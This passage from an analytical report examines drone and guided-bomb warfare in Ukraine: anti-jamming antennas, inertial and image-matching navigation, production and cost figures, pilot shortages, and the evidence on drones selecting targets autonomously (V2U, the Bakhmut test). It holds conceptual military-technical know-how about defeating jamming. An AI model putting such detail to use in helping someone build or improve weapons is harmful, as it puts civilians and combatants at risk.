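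The journalists attribute the improvement to a better antenna. A controlled reception pattern antenna (CRPA) has several small receiving elements. A signal from one direction reaches each element at a slightly different moment, and the electronics can use these differences to cancel the jammer's signal while keeping those from the satellites. Each added element lets the antenna cancel jamming from roughly one more direction. Russia's Kometa antennas had four elements at first, eight by March 2024, 12 by April 2025 and later 16. Some bombs carry two 16-element antennas. UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate* reports that jamming the 32 elements of such a pair takes interference from at least 32 directions at once, which Ukraine can hardly arrange along the whole front.

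Even with the antenna, the bomb still uses satellite signals to reach a point that a person chose, so it is no more autonomous than before. Engineers overcame jamming by improving satellite reception rather than replacing satellite navigation. Slovo i Dilo's *Российские УАБы в 2026 году стали значительно точнее и устойчивее к РЭБ* (2026) adds that accuracy fell slightly between May and July, possibly because Ukrainian jamming crews were adapting.

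### Inertial sensors, cameras and stored maps

A weapon can also navigate without any radio signal. Jamming can't affect an inertial navigation system, which adds up the accelerations and rotations it measures from a known starting point, but small errors accumulate. If an accelerometer reads wrong by a thousandth of the force of gravity, or about 0.01 metres per second squared, the position error after t seconds is:

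error = ½ × 0.01 × t²

A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² puts an inertial system's estimated position off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Errors in the gyroscopes, which measure rotation, add to this drift. Better sensors reduce it but cost more. An inertial system is therefore a good backup for a bomb that loses satellite signals for the last minute of its flight, but a poor one for a drone that flies for an hour.

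Any error in an inertial system's starting position also carries over into the positions it calculates later. JDAM bombs missed by up to 1.2 kilometres in 2023, although Adevărul calls them immune to jamming because they have inertial sensors. According to the Ukrainian assessments, Russian jammers also disrupted the aircraft's navigation, so some bombs may have started their glide with the wrong position.

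Visual odometry estimates movement by comparing successive camera images. Software uses the drone's height and the number of pixels the ground shifts between two frames to calculate how far the drone has travelled. The method needs no map, but its errors add up over distance, much as an inertial system's do over time. A drone that overestimates distance by 1 percent is a kilometre out after 100 kilometres, and a heading error of one degree puts it 1.7 kilometres to the side over the same distance.

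Matching camera images to a stored map avoids this accumulation. The software finds the part of a satellite image that best fits the camera image, and each successful match replaces the old position estimate, so accuracy depends on the camera and the map rather than the distance flown. The main danger is that the software mistakes one field or village for a similar one and steers the drone towards the wrong place. To reduce this risk, it searches only near the drone's estimated position. With the inertial error above, the search area is about 10 square kilometres after ten minutes. Designers therefore combine the methods, using inertial sensors or odometry to cover the gaps between matches.

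The methods cope differently with bad conditions.

| | Inertial sensors | Visual odometry | Matching to stored images |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the error behaves | Grows with time | Grows with distance | Doesn't accumulate, but a false match can cause a large jump |
| Night | No effect | Needs enough light or a thermal camera | Same, and a thermal picture looks different from a daylight map |
| Cloud or fog below the drone | No effect | Stops working | Stops working |
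| Snow | No effect | Even snow leaves little to track | Hides fields, tracks and other details shown on the map |
| Water or uniform fields | No effect | Little to track | Little to match, or many similar places |

A drone can fly beneath the cloud, but its camera then covers less ground at a time and more guns can reach it. Some cruise missiles instead measure the height of the ground with radar and compare the profile with a map. This works at night and through cloud, though not over flat ground. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that Britain's Storm Shadow missile resists jamming partly because it carries a terrain map.

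*Российские беспилотники научились ориентироваться без GPS и ГЛОНАСС* (2026) describes a system from Geoscan, a Russian drone company, for navigating without GPS or GLONASS. The system builds a map of landmarks from satellite images before the flight. At a three-day contest, one of Geoscan's drones took off, flew a set route and tracked its own position, and the system won the navigation category. Geoscan claims that it works over hundreds of kilometres. Night flight was still a problem, and the company was developing a version with a thermal camera for it.

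### Camera navigation on long-range drones

Ukraine's defence ministry described its use of image matching in June 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. An operator flies a middle-strike drone to a designated square on the map, and software then takes over, comparing roads, rivers and terrain with satellite images loaded before launch. Planners also use AI to choose routes that avoid Russian jammers and air defences. The ministry gave no figures for accuracy or for the number of drones with the system.

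Fire Point, a Ukrainian maker of long-range drones and missiles, uses the same technique to make the final correction to the flight. Its chief executive, Iryna Terekh, said in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that this doesn't significantly change how people use drones, because she believes a human should still make the final decision.

In October 2026, Zelensky's adviser Serhii Beskrestnov reported that Russia had put image matching on two jet-powered versions of the Geran, its long-range attack drone. He says in UA.News' *Russia has equipped the Geran-4 and Geran-5 with electronic warfare-resistant navigation systems* that ordinary Google satellite pictures are good enough for basic navigation, and that Russia had long used the technique on smaller drones such as the Molniya and the Lancet. The new equipment runs on a flight controller called Susanin. Russia was also improving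 satellite reception, and had doubled the number of elements in the Geran's satellite antennas to 32.

Evidence for the system grew stronger over the autumn. 24 Kanal's *"Герань-5" научилась летать без GPS* cites a Telegram channel's report of a new Geran-5 with image matching, but warns that nobody had officially confirmed it. Ukrainian military intelligence then found Susanin on upgraded Geran-4 drones and said the Geran-5 had it too, according to Adevărul's *„Fără GPS, dar tot ajung la țintă“*. The Geran-4 also carries an American-made magnetometer that reduces gyroscope drift. Beskrestnov says Russian drones photograph Ukrainian territory almost daily, which would keep the stored images up to date.

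UNN's *How the Russians made their "Gerans" even more dangerous* describes image matching on the Geran-5 as a backup that is less accurate than satellite navigation. It works less well at night, and the length of shadows also affects it. The article adds that Russia's Kh-101 cruise missiles use a similar system, which the American Tomahawk had first. The principle is decades old, but Russia now uses it on drones it can build in large numbers.

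### The jamming around Kyiv

On December 2, 2026, Russia launched about 30 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in five hours. Attacks that day killed at least nine people, injured 49 and damaged the German embassy, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. Kyiv has two electronic warfare "domes", one against drones that navigate by satellite and one against drones that a pilot steers by radio. Beskrestnov said that evening that Russia was therefore attacking with autonomously guided drones, which jamming had not stopped, and hitting the city practically "at random".

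Jamming can send a drone off course but doesn't destroy it. The drone still has its fuel and warhead, and if it comes down over a city it will probably hit something. UNN's *New technologies in Russian drones* reports Beskrestnov's response to claims that Ukrainian jamming had sent drones into residential buildings, which was that investigators would have to establish the cause of each crash separately. Ukraine makes its own jammers, but Beskrestnov says in Interfax-Ukraine's *Beskrestnov* that all the effective missiles for shooting down these drones come from abroad.

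A Geran-5 launched 400 kilometres from Kyiv would take 40 to 53 minutes to reach the city at its reported cruising speed of 450 to 600 kilometres an hour. Cheap inertial sensors alone would be off by kilometres by then, so the drone could hit a city but not a particular building. Image matching should do better, though Beskrestnov says both methods are still imperfect. His account of random strikes fits these limits. But he is an official with a stake in the city's defences, and a strike that looks random may have been aimed at the city centre.

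The word "autonomous" also covers more than one behaviour. In Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete*, Beskrestnov says that some drones, when jamming stops them identifying their target, look for another until they run out of fuel. He says others may strike without identifying anything precisely, but gives no numbers for either behaviour.

### Operation Spider's Web

Pilots connected through the mobile phone network did most of the flying in Operation Spider's Web, the June 2025 attack on Russian airfields that commentators often cite as a success for autonomous drones. Ukraine's security service had smuggled the drones close to the bases in trucks. Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and the same number of operators.

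The security service's claim about AI applies only to the drones that lost their signal and continued to their designated targets. The service did not specify in its statement whether these drones navigated by satellite, inertial sensors or camera. Launching close to the bases made navigation easier, because a short flight leaves little time for position errors to build up.

As described, the software carried out a choice that people had made. But if the Russians had moved a bomber after the planners chose its parking place, a drone flying there would have hit empty concrete or whatever had replaced the bomber.

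### Flying to a place and searching for a target

A drone sent to the coordinates of a bridge or an aircraft factory may fly for hours without contact and still attack what a person chose. A truck or a mobile air defence launcher may be gone by the time the drone arrives. To attack one without a pilot, the drone has to search the area, recognise a suitable object and pick it, which gives the drone much more control than navigation does.

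The same drone may do both, as middle-strike drones do, according to the Ukrainian ministry. In October, Beskrestnov asked Ukrainians not to publish videos of Geran strikes because the footage helps Russian engineers check how well the drones recognise targets.

Navigation errors can also lead designers to rely on target recognition. A drone accurate to 10 metres can dive at a building's coordinates, but one that may be a kilometre out has to recognise the building first, and may mistake a similar one for it. A specialist interviewed by UNN considered full autonomy risky for this reason, saying that an error over 200 kilometres could make a drone a threat to its own side or to civilians. He expected operators to keep guiding drones to the target area, even where software then searches for the target.

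## Mass production and the shortage of pilots

Jamming makes drones miss more often, so an army has to build more drones and its pilots have to fly more missions for each target. Guidance software could reduce both demands, depending on how much it improves the hit rate in practice.

### The cost of a hit

If a share p of drones hits, one hit takes 1/p drones on average. If each drone costs c, a hit costs c/p. A guidance module that raises the hit rate from p to q pays for itself as long as it costs no more than:

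break-even price = c × (q/p − 1)

Suppose a $400 FPV drone hits 75 percent of the time with a module. The module is worth up to $2,000 if the pilot would otherwise hit 12.5 percent of the time, but only $350 if the pilot would otherwise hit 40 percent of the time. These hit rates are assumptions, taken from the range of estimates that soldiers, officials and manufacturers have given without publishing test data.

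| Hit rate | Drones per hit, on average | Cost per hit, without a module | Drones for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8 | $3,200 | 23 |
| 40% | 2.5 | $1,000 | 6 |
| 75% | 1.3 | $530 | 3 |

The last column assumes that attempts are independent, which is often untrue under jamming. If a jammer beside the target stops the first drone, it will probably stop the next seven. The crew then gains more by changing frequency or switching to a cable than by launching again.

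Real modules cost far less than $2,000, and most cost less than $350. RBC-Ukraine puts the price of The Fourth Law's TFL-1 at $50 to $100, and DroneXL (2026) puts it at around $70. The manufacturer VYRIY priced an FPV drone with the module installed at 18,500 hryvnias, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025). The article converts this to $382, but at the exchange rate it uses for another sum, the price would be about $450.

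The companies claim the module gives two to four times as many hits for roughly 10 percent more money, according to Defence Matters. A much smaller improvement would still justify buying it. At $70, the module breaks even if it raises the hit rate from 12.5 to 14.7 percent, or from 40 to 47 percent. This calculation leaves out other equipment, such as the thermal camera on The Fourth Law's night-flying drone, which costs 48,000 hryvnias (about $1,100) in total, according to razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*.

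Official statistics allow a rough check on the hit rates. Romanenko (2026), in *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*, quotes Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, as saying that unmanned systems carried out nearly 357,000 missions in April 2026 and struck more than 160,700 verified targets. That is about 2.2 missions per target, which fits a hit rate of 40 percent much better than one of 12.5 percent. However, many of the missions were presumably reconnaissance or supply flights, and a bomber drone can strike several targets in one flight.

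### Jamming, shells and other reasons for mass production

OSW's *Game of drones* (2025), a study by a Polish state research centre, attributes the demand for mass production primarily to losses at the front. It estimates that 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their target, largely because of jamming and the armour and screens crews add to their vehicles. It also cites an estimate that jamming neutralised up to 75 percent of all drones on both sides in 2024.

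If jamming stops three drones in four, the highest estimate, an army needs four times as many to score the same number of hits. Jajcay's team lost 31 percent of its sorties to enemy jamming, which raises the number needed by only about 45 percent. Ukraine's drone output grew fivefold between 2023 and 2025. Even if jamming had risen from nothing to the highest estimate in that time, it would not account for all of this growth. Both armies were also using drones for more tasks.

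Ukraine first used FPV drones in large numbers because it lacked artillery shells. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) describes the drones as a response to the ammunition shortage of 2023. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study that draws on 38 interviews, also links their importance to shell shortages. Such shortages would give an army reason to want drones even without jamming.

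Russia has more artillery than Ukraine and mass-produces FPV drones too, so the shell shortage can't be the whole explanation. A weapon that costs a few hundred dollars and can chase a moving vehicle is useful even to an army with plenty of shells. Demand remained far above supply. OSW reported in October 2025 that a Ukrainian brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month but needed about 2,500.

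Russia has a separate reason to build long-range drones in bulk. *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence estimates Russia's drone order for 2026 at more than 100,000 and regards it as a systematic attempt to exhaust Ukraine's air defences. A drone serves this purpose if Ukraine fires an expensive missile at it, even if the drone never reaches its target.

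When one side's drones become harder to jam, the other side can end up producing more drones to stop them. Kostiuk and colleagues describe how air defence has shifted towards physically destroying Russian drones as they have become more resistant to jamming. Much of this is done by interceptors, which are drones built to destroy other drones in the air. The Ukrainian Sting interceptor costs about $2,300 and a Shahed at least $35,000, according to the Kyiv Independent. Portal Obronny's *Ukraina potęgą w produkcji dronów* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry wanted to be able to supply nearly 1,000 interceptors a day.

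### How many drones each country makes

Published drone totals often mix up four things. Capacity is what factories could build with enough money and parts. Contracts are what the state has ordered, deliveries are what the army has received, and output includes drones that volunteers or individual units buy. In mid-2025, for example, Ukraine's defence minister put capacity at 4 million drones a year, according to Portal Obronny. The army had received 1.5 million by the end of June, compared with the 2 million that factories could have built in half a year at full capacity.

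Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* gives figures for Ukrainian drone output that roughly double every year from 2023. Zadorozhnyy's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025) reports an announcement by Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, that 2.4 million of that year's FPV drones came through the Defence Procurement Agency and 200,000 through a newer online system.

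The early Russian totals come from Vladimir Putin, as reported in Romanenko's *Putin announces plans to increase Russian drone production in 2024* (2024) and *Putin admits shortage of FPV drones despite daily frontline deliveries* (2025). The later totals come from Ukraine's General Staff, which said that Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than the year before, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026).

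| Year | Country | Drones | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Ukraine | About 5,000 | Output of seven companies | Molloy |
| 2023 | Ukraine | 800,000 | Output, all types | Euromaidan Press |
| 2023 | Russia | About 140,000 | Deliveries, all types | Putin, via Romanenko |
| 2024 | Ukraine | 2.2 million | Output, all types | OSW |
| 2024 | Ukraine | 1.6 million | State contracts, all types | OSW |
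| 2024 | Ukraine | About 1.2 million | FPV deliveries, calculated from the 2025 figure | Zadorozhnyy |
| 2024 | Russia | Over 1.5 million | Deliveries, all types | Putin, via Romanenko |
| 2025 | Ukraine | At least 4 million | Output, all types | Euromaidan Press |
| 2025 | Ukraine | About 3 million | FPV deliveries | Zadorozhnyy |
| 2025 | Russia | About 4 million | FPV output, implied by the General Staff's comparison | RBC-Ukraine |
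| 2026 | Ukraine | Over 8 million | FPV capacity in January | National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine |
| 2026 | Ukraine | 7 million | Planned output, all types | Euromaidan Press |
| 2026 | Russia | 7.3 million | Planned FPV output | Syrskyi, via Romanenko |

There is no comparable Russian total for 2022. Putin ordered the expansion of drone development only that December, according to Savage's *Ukraine conflict*.

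Sources use the figure of 4.5 million drones for Ukraine in 2025 in three different ways. OSW expected the country to make that many drones of all types, including just over 2 million FPV drones. Новини.LIVE's *Украинские производители выпускают 4,5 миллионов дронов за год* reports that the defence ministry aimed to order 4.5 million FPV drones, while Molloy writes that Ukrainian companies produced that many. Since the army received about 3 million, Molloy's figure may be the ministry's ordering target.

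Drones also arrive some time after they are ordered. Bukvy's *State contracts must get Ukrainian army 1.6 million drones* reports that 366,940 drones under the 2024 contracts were still due by the end of that year.

Ukraine's defence ministry said that by October 11, 2026, FPV contracts for the year exceeded the 2025 total by 54 percent and deliveries had grown almost 3.7 times, Interfax-Ukraine reports. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) describes the same announcement in its headline as a jump in production, but the ministry was counting contracts and deliveries. The value of drone contracts doubled in the first half of the year, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026).

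Forecasts of Ukraine's drone output in 2026 vary widely. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) predicts 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone, but its source is a serving soldier and former member of parliament, not the ministry. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque* cites independent analysts who expect 5 to 6 million aerial and naval drones of all types. Zelensky's figure of 10 million, reported in TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*, is for production capacity.

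The Russian figures are even less certain. Savage reports that Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, claimed in July 2024 that the country was making nearly 4,000 FPV drones a day. A full year at that rate would come to 1.46 million, almost Putin's total for every type of drone, so Russia probably reached it only for part of the year. The French TechRadar article attributes to Ukrainian intelligence an estimate of only 1.2 to 1.8 million for more recent annual output. The Financial Times reported a Russian plan for 3.5 million FPV drones in 2026, less than half the number Syrskyi gave. Syrskyi was describing a plan, and a commander asking for more resources has reason to emphasise how many the enemy has.

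Production figures for long-range drones are easier to check, because Ukraine's air defences count the drones as they arrive. In January 2026, Syrskyi said Russia was making more than 400 a day (Euromaidan Press, *Syrskyi*, 2026). UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia* (2026) gives a Ukrainian intelligence estimate for August of about 3,000 jet-powered Gerans and 2,800 older Geran-2s, or roughly 190 a day. Cheaper models probably explain much of the difference, since 24 Kanal reports that Russia planned to build about 11,000 strike drones of all types that month, including the Gerbera.

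The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that launches had stayed near 5,340 a month since the summer and suggested that production or parts supply had reached a limit. Launches later rose to between 6,000 and 6,500 in the busiest months of 2026, according to 24 Kanal, so either any such limit was temporary or Russia was drawing on its stocks.

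### Small firms, state buyers and Russian garages

Ukraine's drone industry grew from many small workshops. OSW counts 41 new aircraft manufacturers in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024. Drones account for nearly all of this growth. Early in the war, volunteer networks paid for much of the equipment that the state failed to provide, and some makers worked at home. Production spread across many small sites is harder for Russia to destroy with missiles, and a small maker can adapt a drone to the unit that will fly it.

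It also produces a confusing range of equipment. By late 2025, Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces were flying more than 250 drone models, which differed in quality and in how crews operated them. This variety may also have widened the range of frequencies that jammers have to cover, which Molloy puts at about 300 to 1,200 megahertz for 2024 and 2025.

In December 2024, the Ukrainian government began requiring makers to certify their drones. According to OSW, this slowed purchases and created new opportunities for corruption. The defence ministry then launched DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace where brigades order directly from approved suppliers. OSW found only about a dozen suppliers on it in October 2025, compared with the more than 160 FPV makers that the security council counted a few months later.

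Brave1, a government programme for defence technology companies, runs another marketplace, where units buy equipment with points they earn for confirmed strikes. Ukrainska Pravda reports that each point buys roughly 10,000 hryvnias (about $242) of equipment and that a strike with a TFL-1 drone earns extra points. The extra points give units a reason to choose guided drones even if the software improves their hit rate only slightly, so growing sales are weak evidence that the software works.

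Separate guidance modules suit this kind of industry. A workshop that assembles frames, motors and radios doesn't need to write targeting software if it can buy a module that fits its drone. The software company can sell to dozens of drone makers and spread its development costs across them. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies keep costs down further by using open-source vision software and training small models on limited data, so that the models run on cheap chips. The companies encrypt the finished software because an enemy can copy hardware within weeks. DroneXL reports that by July 2026 The Fourth Law's module had gone from an add-on to standard equipment on the Kolibri, a state-certified drone from one of Ukraine's largest FPV makers.

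Russia also relies on small workshops for new designs, but the state plays a larger part once a design succeeds. According to Bondar, civilian engineers and volunteers develop drones at the "garage" level and test them in combat, and the state then pays to standardise and mass-produce those that work. The Molniya is one example. Officials do not have to guess which designs will succeed, but developers must show that a new design works before it receives state funding.

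### Chinese parts and American chips

Ukraine assembles most of its own drones but still depends on Chinese suppliers. According to OSW, China supplied nearly 600,000 of the drones under 7 kilograms that Ukraine imported in 2024, or 98 percent. China's share of imported drones over 25 kilograms was only 9.5 percent. Ukrainian factories also buy Chinese motors, batteries, cameras and antennas.

Beijing could cut off these supplies, but how completely is disputed. CSIS says a Chinese ban on selling key drone and electronic components to Ukraine helped shape the Ukrainian industry. Zelensky said in May 2025 that China had stopped supplying drones to Ukraine and the European Union, but OSW found no sign of this in Ukrainian or European trade statistics. Most Chinese goods reach Ukraine through other countries, so a ban aimed only at Ukraine might have little effect. Polish drone exports to Ukraine,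 for example, rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024.

Ukraine's security council says the country has managed to produce components at home, and Molloy describes a Ukrainian substitute for the DJI Mavic, the Shmavik. Neither says what share of parts is still imported, and a drone assembled in Ukraine may count as domestic even if its motors and chips are foreign.

Russia's guidance electronics come from different suppliers. Bondar's April 2026 study covers 705 AI-relevant components recovered from Russian unmanned systems, including processors, memory and sensors. Companies headquartered in the United States accounted for about 69 percent of the memory, 57 percent of the processors and 38 percent of the sensors. Chinese companies accounted for less than 9 percent of the total. A company's headquarters doesn't show where it made a chip or who sold it to the Russians. Most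 of the parts were ordinary commercial electronics, which are hard to keep out of Russia because distributors sell them worldwide.

The small Chinese share applies only to these components, and Russia depends on China for other parts. 24 Kanal reports that the jet engines on Russia's newest Gerans come from China and cost $35,000 to $40,000 each, about as much as a whole basic Shahed. Russia was trying to build its own engines.

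### Too few pilots

Drones are easier to replace than their pilots. If each FPV flight takes 15 minutes, as on Jajcay's team in good conditions, a crew needs an average of two hours per hit at a hit rate of 12.5 percent and 20 minutes at 75 percent. For an army short of pilots, the time saved may matter more than the $2,000 break-even price suggests.

Ukraine has far fewer people to draw on than Russia. Syrskyi acknowledged this in Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine’s top commander says Russia plans big boost in drone production* (2026), but said that mobilisation had improved over the previous seven months. Ukraine uses drones partly to make up for its shortage of infantry. Ukrainian military sources cited by OSW say that about a dozen operators with enough drones can defend several kilometres of front that once took dozens of soldiers in trenches. CSIS's interviewees described removing soldiers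 from direct combat as the army's central aim. But replacing infantry with drones moves part of the shortage to drone crews.

Both armies also hunt each other's drone crews. Russia gave this task to its Rubikon drone unit, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*. Killing a crew does more damage than shooting down its drone, because another $400 drone is no use without someone trained to fly it. Ukraine formed its own units to hunt Russian crews, and Syrskyi reported that Ukrainian forces "suppressed" more than 7,700 Russian operator positions in April 2026. "Suppressed" could mean that the crews died or only that they had to stop flying and move.

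Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, told RBC-Ukraine that the answer to Rubikon was to move pilots away from the front. He wanted operators to be able to fly battlefield drones from any city in the country. Autonomy would be the next stage, though he expected full autonomy to take years. Remote control protects the pilot but needs a reliable long-distance link, which a supplier can quickly take away, as the American restrictions on Starshield in late 2026 showed. Someone still has to launch the drone within range of the enemy.

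Guidance software helps inexperienced pilots most. In the $400 example, the module is worth up to $2,000 to a pilot who hits 12.5 percent of the time, but only $350 to one who hits 40 percent. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous functions in as little as 30 minutes to a day, while manual control requires extensive flight hours. Ukrainian schools now teach both manual control and the use of autonomous functions.

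A soldier can learn in 30 minutes of training to select an object and switch on the tracker, but an FPV pilot also needs experience to find hidden targets, judge whether they are military, avoid jammed areas and handle explosives. Shorter training is most useful if software also navigates, or if an experienced operator finds the target.

Russia has money and people but has also struggled to find suitable pilots. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, told the Kyiv Independent in May 2026 that a Russian campaign to recruit students for its drone forces had reached 16 percent of its target in four months. Students feared that commanders would send them into infantry assaults instead. Putiata is on the other side of the war, and the newspaper doesn't say how he knew the figure. It also reports that Rubikon lowered its entry standards as it grew, and that Russian brigades lost their own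 drone teams when the army moved those teams under a central command.

Russia relies heavily on private drone schools to train operators. Bondar found that these schools update their courses faster than state institutions and pass soldiers' complaints straight to engineers. Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, including those in civilian work.

### One operator, many drones

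In the longer term, Ukraine aims to have one person control several drones. Terminal guidance alone does little to make this possible. If the software locks on 1 kilometre from the target during a 10-kilometre flight, it flies only the last tenth of the distance, and the pilot has to fly the rest. To manage several drones at once, an operator needs them to navigate by themselves and send an alert only when they have found something.

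The shortage of radio channels also limits how many drones can fly at once. Each drone that sends video to its operator needs a channel, and teams at the front already compete for a few usable frequencies. Drones that process their own pictures could send a still image of a possible target instead of continuous video. But an operator who approves each attack still needs a working link when making the decision, and jamming may cut the links to several drones at once.

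Drones in a swarm exchange information and coordinate among themselves, for example by dividing up targets so that two don't attack the same vehicle. This is more ambitious than having one person supervise a group of drones. In March 2025, CSIS found only small-scale experiments with swarming in Ukraine and no fully developed swarms. The unmanned attack near Lyptsi spared infantry but still needed operators to steer the machines remotely.

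Little had changed a year later. Kostiuk and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that small teams of people and machines were more practical than autonomous swarms, because communications and software weren't reliable enough. Development continued, and the Kyiv Independent reported in October that Britain had signed an agreement to use Ukrainian battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms, though the agreement isn't evidence that swarms work in combat.

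Even with reliable software, the operator's attention would limit how many drones one person could control. If five drones reach their targets within a minute, an operator who has to approve each attack has an average of 12 seconds to look at each picture. Launching the drones at longer intervals would give the operator more time, but it would let defenders deal with them one by one.

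## Drones that choose their own targets

Drones that search an area, choose a target and attack without human approval could ease an army's shortages of pilots and radio channels. Reports of such drones in Ukraine centre on three cases: Russia's V2U drone, a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in 2024, and a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 that killed three civilians. The evidence is much better for some parts of these reports than for others.

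### What would prove it

A drone that picks its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that follows a target its pilot has marked, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The two differ only in their software and in whether a person made the final decision, so a video of a drone diving at a truck is weak evidence that the drone chose the target itself.

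To show that a drone chose its own target, investigators first have to establish that no person was connected to it when it attacked. If the drone has no antenna, modem or cable, nobody could have steered it.

They also have to establish that nobody chose the target before launch, which is harder. A drone with no link to an operator may be flying to a warehouse that planners picked a week earlier.

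The best evidence of whether a drone chooses its own targets is its software, which can show what kinds of object the drone recognises and how it picks one. Recognition software alone isn't conclusive, because on many drones it only highlights objects for a pilot. But a drone with no link has no pilot, so recognition software on a drone without a radio is much stronger evidence than either the software or the missing radio alone.

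### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. Bondar puts its range at 40 to 60 kilometres, and at over 100 for a petrol-engined version. Russian engineers also built a reconnaissance version with a parachute for landing and extra batteries in place of the warhead.

Ukrainian specialists took apart V2U drones that came down in 2025. The drones from June and July contained LTE modems, which connect a device to the mobile phone network, so an operator could have received video and sent commands. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. They navigated without satellites, using sensors including a laser altimeter.

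The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody was connected to the later drones. An operator would have needed it to send commands, and jamming can't explain its absence. But Bondar doesn't say how many drones the specialists examined, and Russia may have flown other V2Us with modems at the same time.

But the missing modem doesn't show how the V2U finds its target, since a drone that flew to fixed coordinates wouldn't need a modem either. The modem in the earlier drones also doesn't prove that a person chose their targets, because those drones could have used it only to send back pictures.

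Evidence about target selection comes from the onboard computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin on a Chinese circuit board. Bondar writes that it "reportedly" runs YOLOv5, a freely available object detector. Such a detector draws boxes around the objects it detects in each camera image and gives each box a class, such as "truck" or "person", and a confidence score. The designer sets a minimum score and writes the rule that an autonomous drone uses to select its target from the boxes that pass, such as taking the one with the highest score.

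Bondar writes that the V2U detects vehicles, infrastructure and human activity from contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", which is puzzling because YOLOv5 assigns objects to classes. A drone that uses those classes can tell a car from a tank as well as its training allows, while one that targets whatever stands out is far less discriminating. The published description doesn't make clear which the V2U does, though the difference matters a great deal to anyone on the ground.

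Bondar writes in the study's summary that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system in combat, but elsewhere states without qualification that the V2U searches for, identifies and selects targets by itself. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

Bondar describes a "reported case" from May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians. They circled, then attacked together. Bondar concludes that the drones selected their targets and made decisions as a group.

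The date weakens that conclusion. V2Us recovered over the following two months still had modems, so the drones that flew in May probably had them too. An operator watching their video could have ordered the change of course. The drones could also have been programmed to circle so that the whole group could arrive before the attack began. Bondar also doesn't explain how anyone learned the Russians' planned route, so it is hard to say that the drones left it.

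The study doesn't report how many people this attack killed or injured. Its summary states only that Russia kept using the system despite "resulting civilian casualties".

V2Us reportedly fly in formations of six or seven, at different heights. If air defences shoot one down, the others take evasive action and then regroup. The later drones had no radio to coordinate this. Bondar suggests that each drone uses its camera to recognise the others by distinctive markings on their wings.

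The study calls this interpretation "inferential" and says that nobody can confirm it with certainty. The markings might simply help Russian crews tell the drones apart, and drones that follow the same stored route at different preset heights would stay together for a while without seeing one another. Examiners could test the idea by checking whether the recovered software recognises the wing markings, but Bondar reports no finding that it does.

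### The test near Bakhmut

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, told the magazine New Scientist that the Ukrainian side had once sent out drones to kill without human control. He spoke at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy in London, and the magazine published his account in June 2026.

According to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), the test used ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which the software looked for and attacked targets. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. He said this was a single test that nobody had repeated on a larger scale.

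The quadcopters sent back no video, and nobody watched or filmed the attack by other means. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and found what Kokhanovskyy described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The claim that the quadcopters killed the soldiers and destroyed the truck is an inference from what the crews saw afterwards.

The inference is plausible but far from certain. Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar were among the most heavily shelled places on the front, and artillery or a piloted drone could have killed the same soldiers earlier. Pictures of the area just before the test or debris from the quadcopters beside the bodies would help to rule this out. Neither SOFX nor Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) mentions such pictures or debris.

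Even if a separate drone hit each soldier and the truck, seven of the ten drones are also unaccounted for. They either missed, crashed or attacked something that the later crews didn't find. The last possibility is worrying because the weapon is designed to attack everything it sees.

The date of the test is also vague. Kokhanovskyy said in June 2026 that it took place about two years earlier, and SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. But Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023, and by mid-2024 the Russians were attacking Chasiv Yar. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a small local counterattack, or either the date or the mention of a counteroffensive may be wrong.

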